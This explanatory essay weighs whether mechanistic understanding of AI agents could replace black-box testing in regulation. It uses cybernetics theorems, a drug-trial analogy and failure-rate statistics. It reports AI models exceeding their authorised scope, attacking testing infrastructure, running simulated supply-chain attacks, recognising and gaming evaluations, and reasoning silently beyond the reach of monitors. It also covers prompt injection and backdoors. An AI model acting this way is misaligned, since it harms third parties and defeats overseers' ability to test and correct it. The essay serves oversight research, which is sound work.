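# Governing AI agents by their inner workings: can mechanistic understanding replace black-box regulation?

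## The question and its terms

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or an email account. Regulators and developers mostly oversee agents from the outside, by testing what they do, keeping records of what they did and setting rules for the companies that build them. Some researchers think oversight should rest instead on a working model of what goes on inside the agent.

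*Sectoral Coupling in Linguistic State Space* (Dumbrava, 2025) makes an ambitious version of that claim. The paper proposes a design for agents whose beliefs are ordinary sentences, with a set of numbers for how strongly each function of the agent (perception, planning, memory and so on) influences the others. Dumbrava writes that knowing those numbers means "moving beyond black-box approaches to agent regulation" and would help engineers design architectures that are "inherently more stable, robust, and amenable to safe and aligned governance".

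In that passage, Dumbrava uses "regulation" primarily to mean controlling what an agent believes, by filtering its beliefs or inserting new ones, rather than law. He treats governance as a further use of the same knowledge. The paper leaves validation of the model to future work, but the argument behind the claim does not depend on this design. Other researchers make parts of the same argument about ordinary neural networks, and a public regulator could ask whether knowing how an agent works would help in either case.

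### Agents and their architecture

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out tasks whose intermediate outcomes are uncertain, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, use websites or hand work to other agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the agent is running, so a developer cannot list them beforehand.

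An agent combines a language model with tools, a long-term memory and often some internal checks. The "inside" of an agent can therefore mean the connections between these parts, which engineers wrote and can read, or the inner workings of the language model, which nobody wrote.

A cognitive architecture is the arrangement of an agent's functional parts and the paths between them. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to programs that are much older than language models and are made of rules, each with a condition and an action. A thermostat, for example, might have a rule to turn on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. An architecture adds memory and a procedure for choosing among rules. In Soar, the standard example, working memory holds current perceptions and goals, while long-term memory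 holds the rules, facts about the world and past episodes. On each cycle, Soar compares the rules with working memory, ranks the possible actions and carries out the best one, so an engineer can find out why it acted by looking up the rule.

Sumers and colleagues apply this scheme to language-model agents, which they describe by their memory, available actions and decision procedure. They acknowledge that in these agents a model with billions of "uninterpretable parameters" replaces legible rules.

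Those parameters are also called weights. A neural network is a very long calculation. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can print out every one of these numbers, but a single number seldom means much. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that one artificial neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human.

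### What counts as a mechanistic model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) minimally defines a mechanism as a set of parts whose activities and interactions bring about some phenomenon. The entry also quotes a stricter condition from the philosopher James Woodward, that a model of a mechanism must let its user see how the output would change if someone changed the parts. A mechanistic model of an agent therefore describes the agent's internal parts and their causal interactions, and predicts what the agent does, including what it does after someone alters a part.

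In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher of science Craver contrasts models that describe the mechanism behind a phenomenon with models that merely reproduce the phenomenon. A barometer predicts sunny weather without explaining it, and Ptolemy's system gives the positions of the planets without explaining why they move. Craver prefers mechanistic models because they answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, and so give more control.

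Craver also describes two ways a model can seem complete when it isn't. Words such as "encode", "process" and "represent" may stand in for steps that nobody understands. A model may also show how certain parts could produce a behaviour when nobody has checked that the system contains those parts. A diagram of an agent with a box for planning, a box for memory and an arrow between them can be criticised on both grounds.

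An agent's account of its own reasoning is a hypothesis about its inner workings, not a mechanistic model. It is the easiest thing to mistake for one, since anyone can get it by asking a follow-up question. Barez and colleagues explain that the account may be wrong because training rewards fluent and helpful text. A language model may therefore give the kind of reason a person would give for an answer that it had in fact memorized. Rewording the question can also change the account. Further training can make self-reports more accurate, sometimes even about hidden objectives, but a self-report alone cannot establish that the agent has no hidden objective. Researchers can test the account by removing the feature that supposedly drove the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

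A log of the agent's actions is more trustworthy but less informative. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes an agent's run as a path of steps, each with a type of action, an input and an output. If a complete log shows that an agent emailed out a customer list after reading a certain document, that is good evidence that it did so. But the log doesn't show what the agent would have done with a slightly different document, and quite different internal causes could have produced the same entries.

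An insurer might build a statistical predictor by fitting a formula to ten thousand past runs, and forecast fairly well when an agent will fail. Like Craver's barometer, the predictor would be useful until conditions change. Predictors that use activations are harder to categorise. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as deception, from a network's activations. It uses the network's internals, but by itself it shows only that the information is present there. Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic when researchers use what the probe found to intervene on the network and see whether its behaviour changes.

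### Governability

Governability is the degree to which the people responsible for an agent can detect and correct its faults. Ruddell (2026), in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, uses the word more narrowly, requiring that someone be able to detect an error before the model commits to its output and correct it once detected. A system may meet only one of these conditions, for example by reliably flagging errors that nobody can fix in time, or by being easy to correct but giving no sign of when it needs correction. Ruddell also defines governability for a particular model on a particular task, so the same model may be governable when it follows a procedure and ungovernable when it has to spot a contradiction.

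This property differs from accuracy, because an agent that seldom errs may still err without warning. Neither definition mentions mechanisms. An agent with a dependable alarm and a dependable off switch is governable even if nobody can say how it works, so anyone who claims that governability requires a mechanistic model needs to show why.

### Kinds of access

An overseer's access to an AI system limits what the overseer can learn about it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies the software-testing terms black, grey and white box to audits of AI systems and adds a new term, outside-the-box access. Black-box access lets an overseer only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. White-box access lets the overseer inspect or alter the system's weights and activations. Outside-the-box access gives the overseer information about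 how the developer built, trained, tested and deployed the system.

Take an auditor who suspects a chatbot of sycophancy, in this case of fitting its answers to the user's politics.

- With black-box access, the auditor can ask the same question once as a conservative and once as a liberal, and compare the replies. However many pairs match, the next one might not.
- With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier on the model's internal representations and see whether it can tell the two kinds of user apart. If it cannot, Casper and colleagues argue, the auditor has stronger evidence that the model will reliably not show this kind of sycophancy.
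- With outside-the-box access, the auditor can find out whose judgements went into the training data. An unrepresentative group of people suggests particular biases to look for, and a fault that the auditor finds may lead back to a decision by the developer.

The white-box test is not fully conclusive. A model could encode a user's politics without using them, so a successful classifier proves little about whether the model treats users differently. A weak classifier could also miss a difference that exists.

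Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Later authors define these terms differently, so saying that an audit had "grey-box access" means little unless the reader knows which definition applies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning, the further training of a model on chosen examples, as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has an agent's prompts, logs and tool calls but none of the base model's weights, and it includes training data in white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) extends "white-box" to cover full information about a company's activities.

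### The argument in five premises

The case for regulating agents by their inner workings needs all of the following:

1. An agent's behaviour in tests does not settle how it will behave elsewhere.
2. A correct model of the agent's mechanism would settle more, and good regulation needs such a model.
3. Someone can produce such a model, either by designing the agent to be readable or by reverse-engineering a trained network.
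4. With the model in hand, people can correct the agent's faults and make the agent stable, meaning that it stays near normal operation, or returns to it, after a disturbance.
5. A regulator outside the company can obtain the model and check that it is right.

The premise about tests is the most modest of these. Casper and colleagues support it on logical grounds, since no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Barez and colleagues add that two networks can give identical outputs but compute them in very different ways, one using features that generalize and the other using a brittle shortcut.

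Premise 2 combines two claims, that regulators can learn more from a mechanistic model than from tests, and that they need to. The second could be false even if the first is true, because tests, logs and liability might already keep harm low enough. Barez and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own field, asking whether anyone would still need to understand a system's mechanism if some other method could guarantee its safety. They report that safety researchers disagree on whether the need will fade, but they expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

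Producing a model of how an agent works is also different from being able to use it. A designer can make every connection between an agent's parts legible and still have an opaque language model in the middle. A reverse engineer starts with a working network and has to find its legible parts, if there are any. Barez and colleagues warn that even researchers who have located a mechanism, and confirmed by experiment that it causes a behaviour, may still be unable to control that behaviour reliably.

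Better science alone could not make premise 5 true. *AI Forensics* describes the external regulator as a typical black-box investigator, who gets deeper access only if the company cooperates. If that doesn't change, developers would get most of the benefit even if the rest of the argument were sound, and regulators would have to trust developers' reports of what they found in the model.

### What "replace" could mean

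Dumbrava's phrase "moving beyond" does not specify how much outside testing would remain. At the extreme, evidence from inside the network would make outside testing unnecessary. That would require an explanation of the network that is both correct and nearly complete, because the fault may be in a part nobody examined. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that analyses 30% of a network's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception, though such a circuit could be in the other 70%.

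They also recount attempts to explain networks trained on group operations, a narrow mathematical task. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. If one narrow task took three attempts, a regulator would be rash to stop testing a general-purpose agent based on a single explanation.

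A less drastic change would make inside evidence the main evidence and keep tests as a check on it. The model could then have gaps, provided it was accurate, and more reliable than tests, on the questions a regulator has to decide, such as whether an agent conceals its aims. Premise 5 would still have to hold in full, because evidence that only the company can verify is a poor main basis for a decision.

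Evidence from an agent's inner workings might instead add to testing. This requires far less than replacing testing would. Tests must leave some questions open, looking inside must sometimes reveal a fault they missed, and the regulator, or an auditor it trusts, must be able to get access. A probe might be enough, without a complete model or a demonstration of how to make agents stable. Barez and colleagues take this position when they call mechanistic methods "a complement to lighter-weight approaches", and the assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* follow the same pattern, with each level adding deeper access to what auditors had at the level below.

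Mechanistic analysis needs to be justified even when it only supplements black-box regulation, because it takes computing power and a good deal of researchers' time. Barez and colleagues advise anyone planning a large investment in it to estimate the gain in safety against other uses of the same resources. For a regulator, the alternative is usually more testing, so the comparison depends on whether that testing would have found the same faults.

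## Does a regulator need a model of what it regulates?

Premise 2 includes the claim that good regulation needs a correct model of the agent's mechanism. A much-cited theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to prove this. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that making a model is "compulsory" for anyone who designs a successful control system. By "regulator" they meant anything that keeps something else steady, and their examples include an airport control tower and the part of a cow's brain that holds its blood temperature constant. A public agency that oversees AI agents is also a regulator in this sense, and it responds with approvals, restrictions and suspensions.

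### The good regulator theorem

The theorem has three variables: the state of the system (S), the regulator's response (R) and the outcome (Z). Each state has a fixed probability, and a fixed table gives the outcome for every pair of state and response. The designer chooses how the regulator responds to each state and can make that response random.

Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy:

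H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

H(Z) is zero when the outcome is always the same, and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as the table allows. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator gives only one response to each state, so R is a function of S. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

Take a room with a unit that can heat, cool or stay off. The weather is cold, mild or hot, with equal probability, and the room ends up at these temperatures:

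| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 15° | 10° |
| Mild | 25° | 20° | 15° |
| Hot | 30° | 25° | 20° |

If the unit stays off, the room is at 15°, 20° or 25° equally often, and the entropy is about 1.58 bits. Suppose a thermostat heats on cold days, cools on hot days and tosses a coin to choose between "heat" and "off" on mild days. The room is then at 20° five times out of six and at 25° otherwise, which lowers the entropy to 0.65 bits. If the thermostat instead always stays off on mild days, its response is a function of the weather, the room is always at 20° and the entropy is zero.

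The general proof works the same way. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator gives responses that lead to two different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always produced that outcome in that state, the probabilities would become more unequal, which would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. If there are several such responses, the designer can keep only one without changing any outcome, which leaves a single response for each state.

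### Why it proves less than its title

The thermostat in this example is a three-line lookup table. It contains no information about air, walls or heat, yet it counts as a model. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator can qualify even if it gives the same response in every state. For example, if a cellar stays at 12° in all weather, a heater that is always off is a perfect regulator, and so by this definition it is a model of the weather.

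Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Harwood borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which would score almost perfectly on this measure.

The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state of the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) objects that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator with indirect information and then, without saying so, give it the state itself. For AI agents, this assumes away most of the difficulty, which is that an overseer can't always see whether an agent is concealing its aims.

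So the theorem does not show that a regulator needs a mechanistic model, one that predicts what happens when someone changes a part. If a builder knocks a hole in the wall of the room, the three-line table may stop working, and it wouldn't help anyone write a new one. There is also practical reason to doubt the slogan. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

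Conant and Ashby's paper contains a better argument for looking inside an agent, which is that regulation works better when it acts before an error occurs. A centre in a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat once the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the body can react before its temperature falls. Regulation that waits for an error always leaves some variation in the outcome, whereas regulation that responds to the cause can in principle remove all of it. An overseer who could read a warning inside an agent before it acted would have the same advantage. But the cow's nerves provide an early signal without an account of its metabolism, and a probe might similarly give an overseer a warning without an account of how the agent works.

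### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first drops the assumption that the regulator sees the state. His regulator receives some data, X, which may leave the state uncertain, and aims for the best average outcome by whatever standard of value the designer chooses. Its best response depends only on the probability of each state given X (the posterior), so two values of X that lead to the same probabilities call for the same response. But the regulator need not calculate any probabilities, because a large enough lookup table from values of X to responses would behave identically.

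To get a real model, Wentworth adds a memory and a second round of information. The regulator sees X, stores a summary of it, M, and loses the original. Later it receives Y, which determines what decision it faces, and it has to respond using only M and Y. He also makes two assumptions:

- Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as possible without making any decision worse.
- The possible decisions are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one value of Y calls for different responses.

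Under these conditions M must contain exactly the posterior. If two readings lead to different posteriors, some later decision will depend on the difference, so M has to preserve it. Storing the difference between readings that lead to the same posterior would be a waste, because no later decision can depend on it.

Suppose the thermostat reads a barometer in the morning but doesn't receive information until the evening about whether the room will hold a party, a wine collection or wet paint. It has to store how likely each kind of weather is, instead of a fixed response such as "cool", and work out the response in the evening.

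An inspector who only has to decide once whether to approve an agent can discard everything except the verdict, but an agency that may later have to judge a new tool, a new kind of attack or an accident has reason to keep much more information. Craver made a similar case for mechanistic models.

The repair still does not establish premise 2. The regulator must store a set of probabilities about the system's state, but that state could be a list of how often the agent fails at each kind of task, which an agency could estimate from tests alone. The result also assumes a regulator that makes perfect decisions with the least possible memory, and no real agency does this.

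### Requisite variety

A regulator also needs enough different responses. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) treats regulation as a game played on a table like the one for the room. The disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the resulting cell is the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so a regulator with c responses can bring at most c disturbances to the same outcome. With r disturbances, there must be at least r/c different outcomes.

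The table for the room meets this condition. If the cooling breaks, the thermostat has only two responses to three kinds of weather. Since 3/2 is more than one, the room must have at least two different temperatures across the three. The best the thermostat can do is keep the room at 20° on cold and mild days and let it reach 25° on hot ones.

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. Its entropy form, with D for the disturbance and E for the outcome, is:

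H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known, and is zero if the regulator always responds to a given disturbance in the same way. The condition on columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof is one line:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

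For a regulator that doesn't respond at random, the entropy of the outcome is therefore at least H(D) − H(R). The weather has 1.58 bits of entropy and two responses can supply at most 1 bit, so the outcome has at least 0.58 bits. In the room with broken cooling, the lowest achievable entropy is 0.92 bits, because the law gives only a lower bound, which the regulator may not be able to reach with a particular table.

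Suppose an agent can fail in a hundred ways, and an agency has four possible responses: it can approve, restrict, suspend or ban the agent. If no single response brings two of those failures to the same result, the agency will face at least 25 different results, however well it understands the failures. An agency that knew exactly which internal part had caused a fault, but could only suspend the agent, would be no better at repairing the fault than an agency that didn't know. This is a problem for premise 4, because knowledge of a mechanism helps with control only if someone can act on it in enough different ways.

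But an off switch breaks Ashby's condition, because it brings a hundred different failures to one outcome, a stopped agent. Ashby allows for this. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes is divided by k, so when k is 100 the minimum no longer exceeds one. One crude response can therefore be enough, provided that people can do without the agent whenever they stop it and that they stop it in time. If the agent has already emailed out the customer list, stopping it produces a different and worse outcome.

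### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. Drug regulators can accept this because randomised trials assign patients to a treatment or a comparison by chance. A large enough difference in outcomes between the groups is evidence that the treatment works, even if nobody knows how.

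Some writers on medical AI also conclude that testing should take priority over explanation. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes one version of the argument, that the findings of rigorous tests are "frequently more reliable" than the theories meant to explain them. Surgeons, for example, long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations, on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that the theory was false.

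The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a stronger example because part of the assumed mechanism was right. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, are at higher risk of sudden death, and some drugs suppress those beats. It was reasonable to hope that the drugs would also prevent deaths, but the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that nobody knew whether they did.

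After an encouraging pilot study, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began enrolling patients in June 1987. Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes a double-blind trial at 27 clinical centres. Before assigning patients to drug or placebo, doctors gave them the drugs openly and kept only those whose extra heartbeats the drugs suppressed.

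In April 1989 the investigators stopped testing two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Irregular heartbeats, which the doctors had hoped to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, a death rate about 2.6 times as high. Pratt and Moye's *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* gives the preliminary figure as 3.6 times. The investigators then tested the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, which they also stopped early because of excess deaths.

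A defender of mechanistic models could fairly reply that the doctors' model was incomplete. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that earlier safety data had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in patients with heart disease. But it took a count of deaths to show how much the missing part mattered. An overseer of AI agents could make the same mistake. Engineers might find an internal signal that accompanies deception, suppress it, and confirm that it has gone. They would still have to measure the deception itself, because the agent might deceive people as often as before, or more often.

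### Whether agents are enough like patients

Clinical trials can substitute for knowing how a treatment works when future patients resemble those in the trial, patients do not change their behaviour to influence the result, and the treatment changes slowly. AI agents only partly meet these conditions.

Even in medicine, similarity between patients is a limited basis for applying findings from one group to another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings from heart-attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. The problem is often worse in machine learning. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* also presents the opposing view that a medical model can perform worse when another hospital in the same city adopts it, because the data there differ.

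Agents are in one way easier to test than medicines, because two copies with the same weights are more alike than any two patients, and a tester can run them thousands of times. But their tasks, tools and stored memories differ from one user to the next. A regulator could approve an agent only for tasks it has been tested on, much as drug agencies approve a medicine for named conditions. This would work better for an agent that processes insurance claims than for one sold as able to do anything on a computer.

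A developer can change an agent's model, instructions or tools overnight, whereas the human heart did not change during CAST. Conant and Ashby's theorem has a similar limit. When the probabilities of the system's states drift, the best response to each state may change, and the regulator then has to change its responses too. Policy could partly control the speed of change in agents if a regulator tied its approval to one version and required new tests after each change. This would take time and money, but it would not require anyone to know how the agent works.

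Strategic behaviour is the hardest of these problems to solve with more trials. An AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Patients' expectations can affect their symptoms, which is one reason drug trials use placebos and double-blind designs, but a patient's body doesn't change its response to get a drug approved. AI developers can also train their models to score well, which drug companies cannot do with patients. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes how AI systems and the organisations that build them learn what evaluators look for, so that scores improve without the systems necessarily becoming safer.

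Trials are still necessary. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) calls the choice between thorough evaluation and explanation a false one, and treats evaluation as the default even where explanation is worth having. But if an agent behaves well because it has recognised the test, repeating that test will keep giving the same misleading result. The regulator then needs evidence from the agent's inner workings or from its behaviour in real use.

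## What testing from the outside can and cannot show

Premise 1 is that an agent's behaviour in tests does not prove how it will behave elsewhere. Taken literally, this is true of any product test. A regulator needs to know how much uncertainty remains after a good set of tests, and whether more remains for agents than for cars or medicines.

### What testing does well

Outside testing measures an agent's behavior, which is what a regulator cares about. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the harm is the same whatever happened inside the model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access. An auditor who queries a system knows for certain that the output came from that system, whereas other kinds of evidence are less conclusive. The same test works on any design, so auditors don't have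 to rewrite it when a developer changes training methods. Testing also costs less than other kinds of audit and exposes no trade secrets. Auditors can do it before release, on situations that have not yet arisen.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to check hiring software for bias before its first use and every year afterwards. The auditor can compare outcomes for different groups of applicants without understanding how the software ranks them.

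Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests have blind spots, such as what a developer intended and whether it followed good practice. To decide how much further access an auditor needs, they propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. A law could presume an agent either safe or unsafe until tests show otherwise. If the law presumes the agent unsafe, somebody has to decide how many clean tests are enough to overturn that presumption.

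### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester runs an agent n times and sees no failures. If the agent fails at a rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for large n is p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

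After 10,000 clean tests, the agent could therefore still fail 3 times in 10,000, or about 3,000 times a day if people use it ten million times a day. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million clean tests. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. Making 3,000 mistakes a day might be acceptable for an agent that sorts receipts, but probably not for one that can make bank transfers.

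In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed instances. This is good evidence against frequent sabotage in the situations they tested, but it can't rule out sabotage that occurs once in a million runs.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this problem when it used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its capability tests. It warned that the counts were lower bounds because the monitor might miss some instances. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a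 model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert, but less obvious cheating might not trigger one.

### Rare triggers, long tasks and new surroundings

A sample of ordinary use is unlikely to include an input designed to cause a failure. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in the model. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

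Attackers can also try repeatedly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests on the model it released in September, includes a test of malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these automated attacks, up from 96.23% before. But if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in a separate jailbreak test, which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts allowed.

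Long tasks weaken the bound in a similar way. Ten thousand clean single actions leave a possible failure rate of up to 0.03% per action, and at that rate about 3% of hundred-action tasks would contain a failure. The actions within a task are also not independent, since a wrong note that an agent saves to memory can spoil everything that follows. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks, which take more time and computing power, so they run fewer. A hundred clean runs still leave a possible failure rate of up to 3% per task. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators already struggling with soaring computing costs and the pace of new models.

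Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the surroundings matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

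AISI also tested Astra before its release, in simulated cybersecurity evaluations with the classifiers that normally block such activity turned off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with Astra carrying out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model creating fake identities and pushing malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

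Both results can be correct because they concern different situations. A regulator who had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought Astra was the much safer model in this respect, and one who had seen only AISI's would have thought the opposite. Repeating the same test would have made either regulator more confident without correcting the mistake.

### Models that recognise tests

A test may differ from real use in ways that a capable model can detect. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) gives unrealistic tool responses and inconsistent data as examples. Such evaluation awareness undermines the assumption that tests resemble real use.

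In 2026, testers found many signs of it:

- Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.
- In a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.
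- GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, according to the system card that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

These figures come from different tests and are not comparable. A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even a model that reaches the right conclusion may act no differently.

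In the worst case, an agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, never suspects one in real use, and suspects one in 96% of test runs. Only 400 of 10,000 clean tests would then be informative about real use. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%, or from 3,000 failures a day to 75,000. The Mythos figure does not show that the model behaves this way, but a tester who can't rule it out can't rely on the 0.03% bound.

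OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result should mean. Metagaming alone does not necessarily invalidate a test. A week after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* calls the real-world implications of evaluation awareness unclear.

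If a model recognises that it is being tested, the result could understate or overstate the danger. A model that notices it is in a simulation might attack a target because no real person can be harmed, in which case AISI's 29.2% would be too high. Testers can try to make tests more realistic by using real tasks. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built from more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. An outside regulator would rarely have that many real tasks, and the result also depends on the monitor that raised the flags.

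OpenAI also stresses that it measures metagaming only when the model puts it into words. This measure would miss a model that recognised a test but wrote nothing about it.

### Written reasoning as a partial view inside

Most of this evidence comes from written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, with limited computation for each piece, and it can use what it has already written. Writing down intermediate steps can therefore help it solve hard problems. Anyone who has the text can follow part of the model's reasoning without access to its weights or activations.

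This makes written reasoning more informative than an explanation that a user asks for afterwards, which had no part in producing the answer. The written steps often did help produce it, but a model can also do some of the reasoning in its activations and leave it out of the text.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with contributors from several AI companies and research groups, recommends reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, but warns that this will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last. The method does help at present. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors that read a model's reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only its actions. Longer reasoning is also usually easier to monitor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes written reasoning in its *FMF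 Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) as a chance to stop treating advanced AI as a "black box", but one that technical and commercial pressures could remove.

How long it lasts depends partly on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. If a harmful plan is too complicated to work out silently, some of it has to appear in the text. Researchers therefore test which problems models can solve without writing out their working, and describe the difficulty of those problems by how long a person would need to solve them.

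*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which published AISI's results on 2 December, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

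Other researchers found a similar jump on a broader set of tasks. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks. It estimates that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, gets half of the questions right when they take a person about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses the same tasks and puts Astra's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the set. At the earlier rate, a rise from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 would have taken two to four years. The researchers' median forecast had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

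Nobody knows how well a model's ability to do forty minutes of competition mathematics predicts its ability to do forty minutes of planning for a deception. The trend still matters for oversight because it increases the range of problems that a model could work out without leaving a readable trace.

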